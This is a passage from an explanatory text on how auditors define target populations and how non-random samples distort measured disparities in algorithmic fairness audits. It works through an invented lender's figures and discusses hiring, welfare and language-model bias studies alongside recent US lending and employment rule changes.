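# Target populations and non-random samples in algorithmic audits

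## The audit's question, the target population and the sample

An algorithmic audit examines how an automated decision system treats the people it makes decisions about. Some auditors review documents and code, or interview the staff who run the system. In a quantitative audit, the auditor gathers a set of cases, such as loan applications or patient records, and obtains the model's prediction for each one. The auditor then sorts the cases by group (men and women, say, or Black and white applicants) and computes the same measure for every group. Auditors have used this method on models for criminal justice, face analysis, lending, advertising, hiring and health care.

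An auditor seldom sees every decision. A bank's model may score tens of thousands of applications a year, while an outside auditor gets a few thousand, by buying them, by agreement with the bank, or because the law requires the bank to publish them. Any difference the auditor finds between groups is a difference within that sample. Whether it also holds for the remaining applications depends on how the auditor obtained the sample.

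### What the auditor computes

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, set out the calculation in a form that covers most audits of yes-or-no models. Let M stand for the model's performance on a population, and M1 and M2 for its performance on two groups within it. The disparity is the difference

U = M1 − M2,

where group 1 is the group the auditor believes to be better off, so that U comes out positive if the suspicion is right. M can be any rate that follows from counting correct and incorrect predictions of each kind: accuracy, for example, or the true positive rate, which for a lender is the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves. Most of these rates require the true outcome for every case, and true outcomes can be hard to get.

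An auditor can compute the selection rate, the share of a group that receives the favourable prediction, from predictions and group membership alone. Fairness researchers call the difference between two groups' selection rates the demographic parity gap. Singh and colleagues illustrate it with a model that uses answers to a US household survey to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. The model predicted a high income for 44.0% of white people and 34.8% of Black people in their test data, a gap of 9.3 points.

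The same two rates give an impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Here it is 34.8 / 44.0, or 0.79. Auditors often compare this ratio with 0.8, the threshold of the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring. Under guidelines in the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's regulations (EEOC (2024), a recent edition of a 1978 text), federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact. However, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not if it comes from small numbers or an unusual pool of applicants.

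The rule's legal standing has weakened. In an opinion of 9 June, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the guidelines adopt an unconstitutional reading of Title VII, the federal ban on employment discrimination. A proposal to rescind them has since gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The ratio is still used as a statistical benchmark, including well outside hiring. For example, *Same Model, Different People* (2026), a November study of how reproducible fairness audits are, reports impact ratios for models trained on census and hospital data.

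### Populations, frames and samples

The target population of an audit is all the people or decisions the auditor wants to draw a conclusion about. Usually these are the people who will receive the model's predictions; Singh and colleagues give the example of loan applicants from a lender's area of operation. The auditor needs a frame, which is a list or some other way to reach members of the target population. A lender's application log could serve as one. The sampled population is the set of cases that could have entered the audit data, given how the auditor obtained them, and the sample is the set that did. Selection is any process, deliberate or not, that determines which members of the target population appear in the data.

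Survey statisticians drew these distinctions long before anyone audited a model. In *Sampling Techniques*, a standard textbook, Cochran (1953) used "population" for the aggregate from which the sample comes. He remarked that it should "obviously coincide" with the population about which the researcher wants information, but knew that it often does not. In a new field, where measurement is difficult, researchers may settle for a population that is compact and easy to sample. Cochran advised them to collect information comparing the two populations, to help show whether inferences to the broader one "can be attempted". He also pointed out that a frame can be impossible to construct, as for the fish in a lake.

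Deming (1961), in *Uncertainties in Statistical Data*, distinguished the universe, the frame and the gap. The universe is everything the researcher wishes to study, "whether accessible or not", and corresponds to the target population. The frame gives access to the universe, or to enough of it to be worth studying. The gap is the part of the universe outside the frame. Deming credited the idea of the frame to the sociologist Frederick Stephan, who had proposed it in 1936.

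Deming's best illustration was a complaint from a member of the United Nations Statistical Commission, who had warned against random sampling because a random sample of Norwegian farms would give the wrong number of pigs, since some pigs live in towns. Deming answered that random sampling was not the cause, because a complete census of the farms would miss the same pigs. The error came from the gap between the farms and the country as a whole. Deming thought the minister of agriculture, who wanted the figure, should decide whether town pigs mattered, since that question could not be settled by statistical theory. He also held that statistical theory supports inferences only about the material the frame covers.

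An audit can miss part of its target population when its sampling frame, the list from which it draws cases, is incomplete. If a lender's log omits applicants who gave up halfway through the form, an auditor who processes every entry still learns nothing about them. The sampled population can also be smaller than the frame, because some people on the list never answer a request for data and some files are locked, so these cases had no chance of entering the audit.

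In a probability sample, every member of the frame has a known, non-zero chance of selection, though the chances need not be equal. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) simulates audits that each take half their cases at random from one group and half from the other, whatever the groups' shares of the population. Members of the smaller group are therefore more likely to be selected, but the researchers know both probabilities and can allow for them. A convenience sample consists of whatever cases were available, and nobody knows their chances of selection.

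A large convenience sample can still give a badly wrong estimate. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit by Bit* describes the standard example, a poll by the American magazine *Literary Digest* before the 1936 presidential election. The magazine posted ballots to 10 million people, whose names came mostly from telephone directories and car registrations, and got 2.4 million back. The returned ballots indicated a clear victory for Alf Landon, but Franklin Roosevelt won in a landslide. Owners of telephones and cars were richer than other voters and tended to favour Landon, and among the people sent ballots, Landon's supporters were more likely to return them.

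### Why random selection gives a margin of error

An auditor who draws cases at random can say how far the result is likely to lie from the figure for the whole frame, even without knowing that figure. Deming explained why with an imaginary experiment in which an auditor has processed every case in the frame and written each result on a numbered card. The auditor draws a sample of cards using random numbers, computes the estimate, puts the cards back, and repeats this 10,000 times. The estimates scatter around a central value, and the standard deviation of the scatter is the standard error. Because the auditor fixed the chances of selection, the size of this scatter follows from probability theory. It depends on the number of cards drawn and on how much the cards vary. A single sample, if it is large enough, can be used to estimate that variation, so the auditor never has to carry out the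 10,000 repetitions. Relying on random selection in this way took hold in the 1920s, and Fienberg and Tanur (1995) trace the idea in the work of the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Ronald Fisher, in both surveys and experiments.

For a selection rate the calculation is short. If a group's rate is M and the auditor draws n of its members at random, the variance of the estimated rate is M(1 − M)/n. When the auditor samples the two groups independently, the variances add, so the standard error of the disparity is

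√( M1(1 − M1)/n1 + M2(1 − M2)/n2 ).

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error. An auditor can also calculate it for a convenience sample, but the result describes how much estimates would vary under random sampling, which the auditor didn't use.

Even with a proper random sample, the margin of error measures only how closely the sample agrees with what the same methods would find if applied to the whole frame. Deming warned that a small standard error does not mean "that the frame was satisfactory", and *Bit by Bit* adds that the margins surveys report typically include only sampling error.

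In current research, random sampling usually means sampling from a file. In *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (2026), for instance, the auditor queries cases in random order from held-out test data, a portion of a dataset that was not used to train the model. For the true positive rate, the researchers first discard every case without a positive outcome, so they sample from a smaller pool. This gives a probability sample of the pool, but generalizing from the pool to the people a deployed model will be used on needs a separate argument. The same limit applies to the intervals in *Same Model, Different People*. The study marks a verdict as unsettled when the 95% interval around a gap or ratio contains the pass mark, which is good practice but accounts only for chance in the draw.

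### Why the population comes before the sample size

Singh and colleagues wrote their tutorial to help auditors decide how many cases they need. The auditor tests whether the disparity exceeds some tolerated level, U_tol, which can be zero. The required number of cases is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × (σ1²/p1 + σ2²/p2) / (τ − U_tol)².

Here τ is the disparity the auditor expects to find, p1 and p2 are the shares of the sample that come from each group, and σ1² and σ2² are the groups' variances, equal to M(1 − M) for a selection rate. The terms z₁ and z₂ set the tolerance for mistakes, and are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a disparity of size τ. For the income model, with the best split between the groups, the auditor needs 855 cases to test the gap in selection rates and 1,379 to test the gap in true positive rates.

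Singh and colleagues write in their tutorial that the auditor must define the target population before doing any of this. Every quantity in the formula except the error tolerances and the chosen split depends on a rate in some population, so an auditor who has not specified the population has no definite values to enter. Often the auditor cannot sample the target population at random, and the cases collected may not match it. Singh and colleagues say the auditor must then state the inferences in terms of the sampled population. They cover both points in one short paragraph, and do not explain how to word such a statement or whether anything more can be learned about the target population.

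### An invented lender

To illustrate the difficulty, suppose a lender receives 20,000 applications from its service area in one year, 15,000 from group A and 5,000 from group B. People apply either online or at a branch, and a model decides every application. Half of group A applies online, compared with 40% of group B. The model approves 70% of group A's online applications and 60% of its branch applications. For group B, the rates are 65% and 40%. The target population is all 20,000 applications from that year.

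An auditor obtains 4,000 of these records, 3,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B, the same three-to-one ratio as in the full year. In each group, 80% of the records are online applications. To exclude chance variation, the example assumes that the approval rate for each combination of group and channel in the sample equals the full-year rate.

| | Online: approved / total | Branch: approved / total | All: approved / total | Selection rate |
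|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full year, group A | 5,250 / 7,500 | 4,500 / 7,500 | 9,750 / 15,000 | 65% |
| Full year, group B | 1,300 / 2,000 | 1,200 / 3,000 | 2,500 / 5,000 | 50% |
| Auditor's records, group A | 1,680 / 2,400 | 360 / 600 | 2,040 / 3,000 | 68% |
| Auditor's records, group B | 520 / 800 | 80 / 200 | 600 / 1,000 | 60% |

Each selection rate is an average of the two channels' approval rates, weighted by the share of applications in each channel. For the full year:

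- Group A: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 60% = 65%
- Group B: 0.4 × 65% + 0.6 × 40% = 50%

The disparity is 65 − 50 = 15 points and the impact ratio is 50 / 65 = 0.77. For the auditor's records:

- Group A: 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 60% = 68%
- Group B: 0.8 × 65% + 0.2 × 40% = 60%

The disparity is now 68 − 60 = 8 points and the impact ratio is 60 / 68 = 0.88. If the auditor applies the four-fifths rule from employment, the lender fails on the year's applications but passes on the records.

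The usual statistics don't show that the estimate is wrong. If the auditor treats the records as a random sample, the standard error of the disparity is √(0.68 × 0.32/3,000 + 0.60 × 0.40/1,000), or 1.8 points. The 95% interval then runs from about 4.5 to 11.5 points, well below the true figure of 15. Under the same assumption, the 95% interval for the impact ratio runs from 0.83 to 0.93, so the pass looks secure. If the auditor had drawn 3,000 and 1,000 applications at random from the two groups, the estimate would have been within about 3.5 points of 15 in 95% of samples, and a result as low as 8 would have been extremely rare.

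The auditor's sample of 4,000 records is also large enough. With three cases from A for every one from B and a tolerated disparity of zero, the formula of Singh and colleagues requires 455 cases to detect a disparity of 15 points at the full year's rates, and 1,534 to detect one of 8 points at the rates in the records.

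## How to specify the target population

The invented lender's target population was one year's applications, 20,000 in all. The unit is the application, so one person may be counted more than once. The population covers the whole service area for a full year but leaves out people who didn't apply. It is also limited to a single lender, with whatever model and approval threshold were in use at the time. If the auditor makes any of these choices differently, the disparity can change, even with every record and no sampling error.

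The examples below change one choice at a time and keep the lender's totals at 9,750 approvals from 15,000 applications in group A and 2,500 from 5,000 in group B.

### People or applications

Suppose every applicant in group A applied once, but group B's 5,000 applications came from 4,000 people. At the first attempt the model approved 2,300 of them and turned down 1,700. Of those 1,700 people, 1,000 tried again and 200 succeeded. Group B's selection rate is then:

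- 2,500 / 5,000 = 50% of all applications
- 2,300 / 4,000 = 57.5% of first applications
- 2,500 / 4,000 = 62.5% of people, counting anyone the lender eventually approved

Group A's rate is 65% on all three counts. The disparity is therefore 15, 7.5 or 2.5 points, and the impact ratio is 0.77, 0.88 or 0.96, so the lender fails the four-fifths rule only if the auditor counts applications. All three results are correct. An auditor who wants to know how the model sorts the files it receives should count applications. An auditor who wants to know who ends up with credit should count people, although this ignores the delay and trouble of a first refusal.

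The two counts also differ in real data. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4,197,168 job applications from 3,372,132 people, all screened by algorithms from one vendor, pymetrics. They found that 25.87% of the applications from Black applicants went to positions where the screening had an adverse impact on Black applicants, while 30.70% of Black applicants had applied to at least one such position.

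The unit can also be smaller than an application. A lender may decide separately whether to approve a loan, how much to lend and what interest rate to charge, and each decision can have its own disparity.

### Place, period and model version

Now suppose that the service area consists of a city and its suburbs, and that the lender replaced its model on 1 July.

| | Group A: approved / total | Group B: approved / total | Disparity | Impact ratio |
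|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole area, full year | 9,750 / 15,000 (65%) | 2,500 / 5,000 (50%) | 15 points | 0.77 |
| City only | 3,000 / 5,000 (60%) | 1,900 / 4,000 (47.5%) | 12.5 points | 0.79 |
| Suburbs only | 6,750 / 10,000 (67.5%) | 600 / 1,000 (60%) | 7.5 points | 0.89 |
| January to June | 5,250 / 7,500 (70%) | 1,500 / 2,500 (60%) | 10 points | 0.86 |
| July to December | 4,500 / 7,500 (60%) | 1,000 / 2,500 (40%) | 20 points | 0.67 |

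The gap for the whole area, 15 points, is wider than the gap in the city or in the suburbs because four-fifths of group B's applications come from the city, where the model approves a smaller share of each group, while two-thirds of group A's come from the suburbs. An auditor who wants to know whether applicants from the same place fare equally well needs the separate figures for the city and the suburbs. The 15-point gap measures how the two groups fare with this lender overall, including the effect of where people live.

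The full-year gap of 15 points also averages two models, the old one with a gap of 10 points and the new one with a gap of 20. If the lender is deciding whether to keep the new model, the population should begin on 1 July, when that model came into use. The auditor then has half as many cases and no data on how the new model performs in the first half of the year.

Audit results can change over time even when nobody changes the model. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, audited the recruitment service of Barcelona Activa, a city agency whose staff use a commercial platform to find and shortlist candidates for employers. The gap between men's and women's shortlisting rates narrowed from about 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to less than 1.3 in 2022, with no documented retraining or deliberate intervention. Shortlisting rates for both sexes fell over the same years, from around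 18% to around 9%. Halving both rates would by itself have cut the gap to about 3.3 points, so the relative gap shrank too. Galdón-Clavell could not tell whether the gap narrowed because women were treated more fairly or because competition for places became tougher. Audits of the service in 2017 and 2022 would have reached different conclusions.

The cut-off belongs in the definition too, because many models produce a score and someone has to decide how high it must be. Suppose the lender raises its cut-off and approves 45% of group A and 30% of group B. The disparity is still 15 points, but the impact ratio falls from 0.77 to 0.67. When pymetrics publishes results, it counts an applicant as recommended if the score is above 0.5. According to Bommasani and colleagues, some of its clients divide the recommended applicants into two grades, and others sort applicants into fifths. If a client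 interviews only the top fifth, the selection rates at 0.5 don't describe its interview decisions.

### Who gets as far as applying

A model makes predictions only about the people who reach it. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020) point out in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that some process selects these people from a larger population, and that they may have no choice about being selected. A model used to inform judges' pretrial release decisions scores only people whom the police have arrested. A lending model scores only applicants, some of whom applied on their own and some in response to the lender's offers. If the police target racial minorities, or if a lender's staff screen people out before they apply, a model can meet every fairness criterion among the people it scores even though the process that selected them was unfair.

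The lender's auditor can therefore choose from at least three populations. Suppose each applicant applied once. Another 1,250 people in each group wanted a loan but gave up because of something the lender did, such as closing a branch or discouraging them by phone. The service area has 75,000 adults from group A and 50,000 from group B.

| Population | Group A: approved / total | Group B: approved / total | Disparity | Impact ratio |
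|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who applied | 9,750 / 15,000 (65%) | 2,500 / 5,000 (50%) | 15 points | 0.77 |
| Applicants and discouraged people | 9,750 / 16,250 (60%) | 2,500 / 6,250 (40%) | 20 points | 0.67 |
| All adult residents | 9,750 / 75,000 (13%) | 2,500 / 50,000 (5%) | 8 points | 0.38 |

In each row, the rate is a product of two parts:

approved share of the population = share who applied × selection rate among applicants.

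For residents of group A, that is 20% × 65% = 13%, and for residents of group B, 10% × 50% = 5%. The impact ratio is likewise a product, 0.5 × 0.77 = 0.38. Only the 0.77 comes from the model. The 0.5 arises before anyone reaches the model, so an audit of applications cannot detect it.

Applicants are the right population for questions about approval decisions. Adding people who were discouraged from applying takes into account the lender's conduct before the application, which discouraged 20% of would-be applicants in group B and about 8% in group A. This wider population is the hardest to reach, because nobody keeps a list of people who gave up. An auditor would need to survey residents or send testers who pose as customers. The calculation counts discouraged people only as people without a loan, since no one knows how the model would have scored them.

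For questions about redlining, the practice of avoiding whole neighbourhoods because of who lives in them, the target population is all residents. Most residents may not want a loan, and those who do may prefer another lender. A low rate of lending per resident therefore justifies looking further, for instance at how many applications similar lenders get from the same streets, but does not prove redlining by itself. The disparity in percentage points is also misleading here. It is smaller for residents than for applicants, 8 points against 15, only because both rates are low among residents, and the impact ratio is far worse for residents.

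### How US lending rules draw the area

If the lender were an American bank, it would already have an official service area. The Community Reinvestment Act requires regulators to document how well banks lend to low-to-middle income neighbourhoods (Sweet 2026, *Regulators propose overhaul to law governing how banks lend*), so each bank draws an assessment area. Under rules that date from 1995, this area includes the places where the bank has its main office, branches and deposit-taking cash machines. It also includes surrounding census tracts where the bank has made or bought a substantial portion of its loans, according to PolicyRisk's *Bank Regulators Hit Undo on Their Community Reinvestment Rules*.

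An area that depends on past lending could leave out neighbourhoods the bank has avoided. Suppose the bank excludes one district with 25,000 adults from group B, who made 500 applications and got 250 approvals. Among the remaining residents of group B, 2,250 of 25,000 have a loan, or 9%, and the impact ratio for residents rises from 0.38 to 0.69. The selection rate for applicants stays at 50%, with 2,250 of the remaining 4,500 applications approved. The 1995 rules limit this problem by forbidding banks to exclude low- and moderate-income areas arbitrarily, but an auditor studying redlining should still check the boundary before using it.

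The 1995 rules remain in force in late 2026. Regulators adopted a replacement in October 2023, but a federal court blocked it before it took effect. On 31 July 2026 two of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, proposed amending the 1995 rules instead. Orrick's *FDIC, OCC propose CRA reforms following vacatur motion on 2023 rule* (2026) reports that the amendments would leave assessment areas largely unchanged. However, they would narrow the set of loans by limiting examination to a bank's major product lines. Comments were due on 13 October, according to Covington's *The 2026 OCC FDIC Community Reinvestment Act Proposal* (2026). The third agency, the Federal Reserve, did not join the proposal, and its *Community Reinvestment Act 2023 Rulemaking* page states that its Board continues to apply the 1995 regulations.

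Outside auditors of mortgage lending can use data reported under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act as a sampling frame. Lenders must report the loans they make and buy, as well as applications that did not lead to a loan. In February, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, or CFPB (2026), moved to extend this data collection. For 2026, it exempted institutions with assets of $59 million or less. Because the records locate each property by census tract, an auditor can compare them with census counts of residents. An auditor cannot use them to study discouragement, because they leave out people who never applied.

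On 22 April 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule that narrows the ban on discouraging applicants in Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* page, the ban now focuses on statements of intent to discriminate, whereas it used to cover statements that merely create a negative impression. The rule also removes the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its results. It took effect on 21 July (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026).

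The National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers challenged the rule in court on 29 October. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from their lawyers, argues that the old provision stopped lenders from avoiding Black communities when they opened branches or advertised. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts this as the second suit. While the rule stands, a disparity among applicants, or among applicants and discouraged people together, is as informative as before about access to credit but is weaker evidence that a lender broke Regulation B.

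### Pooling several companies

Many companies buy models from the same vendor, so an auditor can define the population as one company's applicants or as everyone the vendor's models have scored. A second lender might use a model from the same vendor and have the same number of applications but the opposite disparity.

| | Group A: approved / total | Group B: approved / total | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
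| First lender | 9,750 / 15,000 (65%) | 2,500 / 5,000 (50%) | 0.77, against group B |
| Second lender | 7,500 / 15,000 (50%) | 3,250 / 5,000 (65%) | 0.77, against group A |
| Both together | 17,250 / 30,000 (57.5%) | 5,750 / 10,000 (57.5%) | 1.00 |

Each lender fails the four-fifths rule, yet the pooled figures show perfect equality. The pooled result accurately describes the vendor's customers as a whole, but it is no use to a member of group B who applies to the first lender.

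Bommasani and colleagues measured how much pooling conceals in practice. Their data cover 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, the vendor pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. It then used the model to decide which applicants to recommend. Employers were unlikely to consider anyone further without a recommendation.

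With all positions pooled, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The impact ratio for Black applicants is 52.5 / 58.3 = 0.90, which is above 0.8. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar aggregate result.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact if the impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant. Of the 772 positions they could test for Black applicants, 136 (17.6%) met both conditions. With so many tests, some positions will meet them by chance, so the researchers also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the flagged positions, here to 5%. This reduced the figure to 10.6%, or about 82 positions. For Asian applicants,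 8.5% of 883 positions met the conditions before correction and 5.3% after. The researchers treat the corrected results as primary, but note that the uncorrected ones may matter just as much for enforcement, since a regulator can choose individual employers to investigate.

The flagged positions were popular. They received 39,986 applications from Black applicants (the 25.87% mentioned earlier), or nearly 490 per position, while the average over all 772 tested positions can't be much more than 200. Part of the reason is probably statistical, since a given gap is more likely to reach significance where there are more applicants. If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants to the flagged positions at the same rate as the most selected group, 11,513 more of these applications would have gone forward.

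Pooling positions can hide disparities, as the paper's doctor-and-nurse analogy shows. If a vendor recommended only men as doctors and only women as nurses, the overall rates could match, but nobody would call the result fair. Exact reversals like this can't explain most of the pymetrics result, because only 17 of 877 positions showed an adverse impact on white applicants, and only 0.5% did after correction. More likely, averaging hid the large gaps in some positions because the gaps in many others were small. Grouping positions by occupation had a similar effect, leaving ratios below 0.8 only for Black and Asian applicants to architecture and engineering jobs.

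Bommasani and colleagues also argue from the law. The federal guidelines behind the four-fifths rule measure adverse impact job by job because they are meant to identify discrimination by a single employer. The guidelines' weaker legal standing does not affect the arithmetic, and an employer filling one job still chooses among that job's applicants. Positions do not correspond exactly to models, however, because in 42 cases different companies shared one model. Each company attracts different applicants, so the same model can have an adverse impact at one company and not at another.

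### One hiring process, several findings

The pymetrics result depends on how many positions the auditor combines, and the Barcelona finding depends largely on which stage of hiring the auditor examines. In Barcelona, candidates register, agency staff match them to vacancies and draw up shortlists, and employers make the final choice. Galdón-Clavell analysed about 497,000 records, each pairing one candidate with one vacancy.

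Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. An auditor who compared only the beginning and the end would report no problem. The hiring data are thin, however, because the agency does not systematically collect results after it sends off a shortlist. The shortlisting stage, which its records cover better, looks different:

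| Shortlisting rate | Women | Men | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs paying under €15,000 | 9.53% | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.43% | 9.45% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.74% | 8.12% | 0.83 |
| Part-time jobs | 12.12% | 11.74% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.00% | 11.87% | 0.76 |

Women were at no disadvantage in the lowest-paid and part-time jobs, but in mid-salary and full-time jobs their shortlisting rate was less than four-fifths of men's. Galdón-Clavell argues that women's preferences can't explain the gap in full-time jobs, because agency staff match candidates to vacancies. Differences in qualifications or experience might explain it, but the data don't cover either.

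Candidates from other EU countries were shortlisted at 0.56 times the rate for Spanish candidates, but the agency forwarded them to employers at only 0.39 times the Spanish rate. Galdón-Clavell treats these figures as indicative because 14.5% of records lack a country of origin and the data do not cover language skills.

The most striking gap arises before any of these stages. People aged 55 and over make up 15.6% of Barcelona's labour force, but none appear in the data. They may never have registered, staff or employers may have filtered them out, or someone may have removed them when preparing the data. Comparing shortlisting rates would not reveal this, because there are no older candidates to compare. An auditor can find the gap only by comparing the data with the labour force, a population outside the agency's records. This supports the warning by Mitchell and colleagues about how people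 come to be subject to a system.

### Populations of prompts and uses

Lenders and employment agencies at least have files on their applicants. A general-purpose language model has no applicants, and people may use the same model to plan a meal or write a job reference. Its developer may have logs of what people ask, but an outside auditor usually has to construct a population of prompts or uses. Even a random sample from a fixed pool of prompts then depends on how someone built the pool.

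Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, built their target population from the American Time Use Survey, which classifies Americans' daily activities into 17 broad categories and 465 specific activities. They dropped 114 entries that were unsuitable or too vague, then paired 268 of the remaining 351 with each of three characteristics (race, gender identity and political ideology), which made 804 pairings to test.

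For each pairing, the language model GPT-5.4 wrote a short scenario with two reasonable courses of action, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The model then played 20 characters from each group, each of whom chose an action. The researchers measured the disparity as the highest group's rate of choosing an action minus the lowest group's. They found 506 cases with a statistically significant disparity, with at least one in each of the 17 categories. In 20 cases that offered a choice between formal and informal communication, for example, Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose the formal option 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

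Alexander and colleagues say plainly that their collection does not estimate how often bias occurs, so 506 / 804, or 63%, is not the share of everyday activities that bias affects. The researchers were looking for disparities. They discarded a scenario early if the gap was small, and the model could rewrite a failed scenario up to three times, using the previous result as feedback. With four independent attempts at the 5% significance level, up to 19% of pairings would produce a "significant" result even if the model treated every group alike. The observed 63% is well above that, so chance is not the main explanation.

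Even without this search, the figure would apply to a list of activities. Most audits choose activities for their likely bias and so end up studying hiring and criminal justice. The survey avoids this, but the list gives a rare activity the same weight as a daily one and includes things that people may never delegate to an AI. Personal agents such as Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots handle travel, purchases and messages, so a sample of the tasks people delegate would probably look different. To estimate how often users encounter a disparity, an auditor would have to weight each activity by how often people use the model for it, and time spent on an activity is a poor guide to that.

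The other choices in lending also apply here. The unit might be a single answer, a conversation or a completed task. Place means country and language. The model version includes its settings. The main results come from GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort, and the researchers re-ran 306 of the cases on two other models. The deployer also matters, because a company that builds a product on the model adds its own instructions, which can change the answers.

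### Broad and narrow populations

The practical argument for a broad population is that it needs a smaller sample. Under the formula of Singh and colleagues, the auditor needs 455 cases to detect the lender's 15-point gap across the whole service area. Testing the city and the suburbs separately takes almost ten times as many if the auditor samples the two groups in the proportions in which they apply. The auditor then needs 499 cases from the city and 4,016 from the suburbs, where the gap is smaller and only one application in 11 comes from group B.

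Even with 4.2 million applications, Bommasani and colleagues did not have enough data to test every position. Following the federal guidance, they tested only positions where at least 30 applicants had reported their race, and about 60% of applicants had not. That left 772 of the 1,746 positions to test for Black applicants. For a group of 30 people with a true selection rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 18 points either way, so a position with few applicants can have a serious disparity and still pass the test.

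A broad population also makes results comparable. Two vendors that each report on all their clients, or one vendor that does so every year, can at least apply the same definition. New York City's rule on hiring tools lets auditors pool data from several employers. Some harms appear only in a broad population. Of the people in the pymetrics data who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation for any of them, more than would be expected if the decisions were independent. An auditor who studied one employer at a time would see each rejection separately and miss this pattern.

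The argument for a narrow population is that it matches a decision someone makes. A lender can change its own cut-off, and an employer can stop using a model for one job, but no one controls the average over 156 employers. A narrow population also fits laws that apply job by job, and its results describe the place where a person applied.

A compromise is to calculate the disparity within each place or position and then average. For the lender, weighting by group B's applications gives (4,000 × 12.5 + 1,000 × 7.5) / 5,000 = 11.5 points. The other 3.5 of the 15 points come from where the groups live. This average needs fewer cases than separate tests, and it removes the effect of the groups applying in different places. But it doesn't prevent cancellation, so the average is still zero for the two lenders with opposite disparities.

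Most audits of a deployed model should therefore report the narrow population first, at the level where someone makes the decision and can change it, with pooled figures beside it for comparison. If the narrow groups are too small to test, the auditor should report them as untested, even if the pooled population passes. For the lender, the definition might read: all completed applications to this lender from its service area between 1 January and 31 December, counted once per application, as decided by the model and cut-off in force on the day. Reporting the 15 points beside this definition makes clear that the figure covers neither people who gave up before applying nor next year's model.

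## How audit data come to differ from the target population

The hypothetical lender's auditor found a disparity of 8 points instead of 15 because online applications made up 80% of the auditor's 4,000 records but only 47.5% of the year's 20,000 applications. Such a mismatch can build up without anyone intending it, through ordinary losses of records between the application and the audit.

### From 20,000 applications to 4,000 records

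Suppose the auditor's frame is the lender's electronic log. The log holds every online application but only 38% of those made at branches, because many branches still file on paper. The lender writes to everyone in the log and releases the files of those who agree to take part. Finally, the auditor drops the files that don't record the applicant's group.

| | Group A, online | Group A, branch | Group B, online | Group B, branch | Total |
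|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applications | 7,500 | 7,500 | 2,000 | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| In the electronic log | 7,500 | 3,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 13,500 |
| Applicant agreed, lender released the file | 3,000 | 750 | 1,000 | 250 | 5,000 |
| Group recorded | 2,400 | 600 | 800 | 200 | 4,000 |

Leaving out the paper files changes the sample most, raising the online share from 47.5% to 70%. The letters raise it to 80%, because online applicants agree more often. Dropping the unlabelled files removes a fifth of the remaining files but doesn't change the mix of channels, since in this example the label is missing equally often in every column. The number of records lost at a step is therefore a poor guide to how much that step changes the sample. The auditor sees only the bottom row, so can't tell how each step changed the sample.

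Real audits can miss people who are absent from administrative records. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) review audits of AI systems in Latin America, Africa and Asia, many by their own organisation, Eticas. One audit examined a Latin American government's model that scores 3.9 million children for risk, using records from seven administrative sources. Many migrant children have no national identification number, so these sources probably under-represent them. The model rated children with national citizenship as high-risk at 1.62 times the rate for foreign children, but that ratio describes only the foreign children who had records.

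Other people never enter the process. Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, point out that auditors can't readily examine jobs that employers fill through personal contacts, because there is no advertisement to answer. Where researchers need people's consent, those who decline are missing too. For instance, the news outlet The Markup recruited a panel of people to install a browser that tracked data from their Facebook and YouTube accounts, so the panel excludes anyone who found that too intrusive.

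Sometimes the records exist but the auditor can't get them. Amnesty International tried to audit Samagra Vedika, a system in the Indian state of Telangana that links records belonging to the same person. It did not get access, so it published its method and its human rights findings instead.

Audit data may also lack the group label. The developers of the child-welfare model deliberately left out indigenous status. The auditors still found higher predicted risk for indigenous children, and they recommended recording indigenous and migrant status for evaluation only. Without that record, the agency cannot monitor the gap using the model's own variables.

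Finally, a complete record can be out of date. If the lender replaced its model on 1 July, a file from March shows how the old model treated someone. The conditions around a system can also change. When Eticas assessed a landslide warning system in Rwanda, it recommended adding population and construction data so that the risk maps would reflect where people now live and build.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

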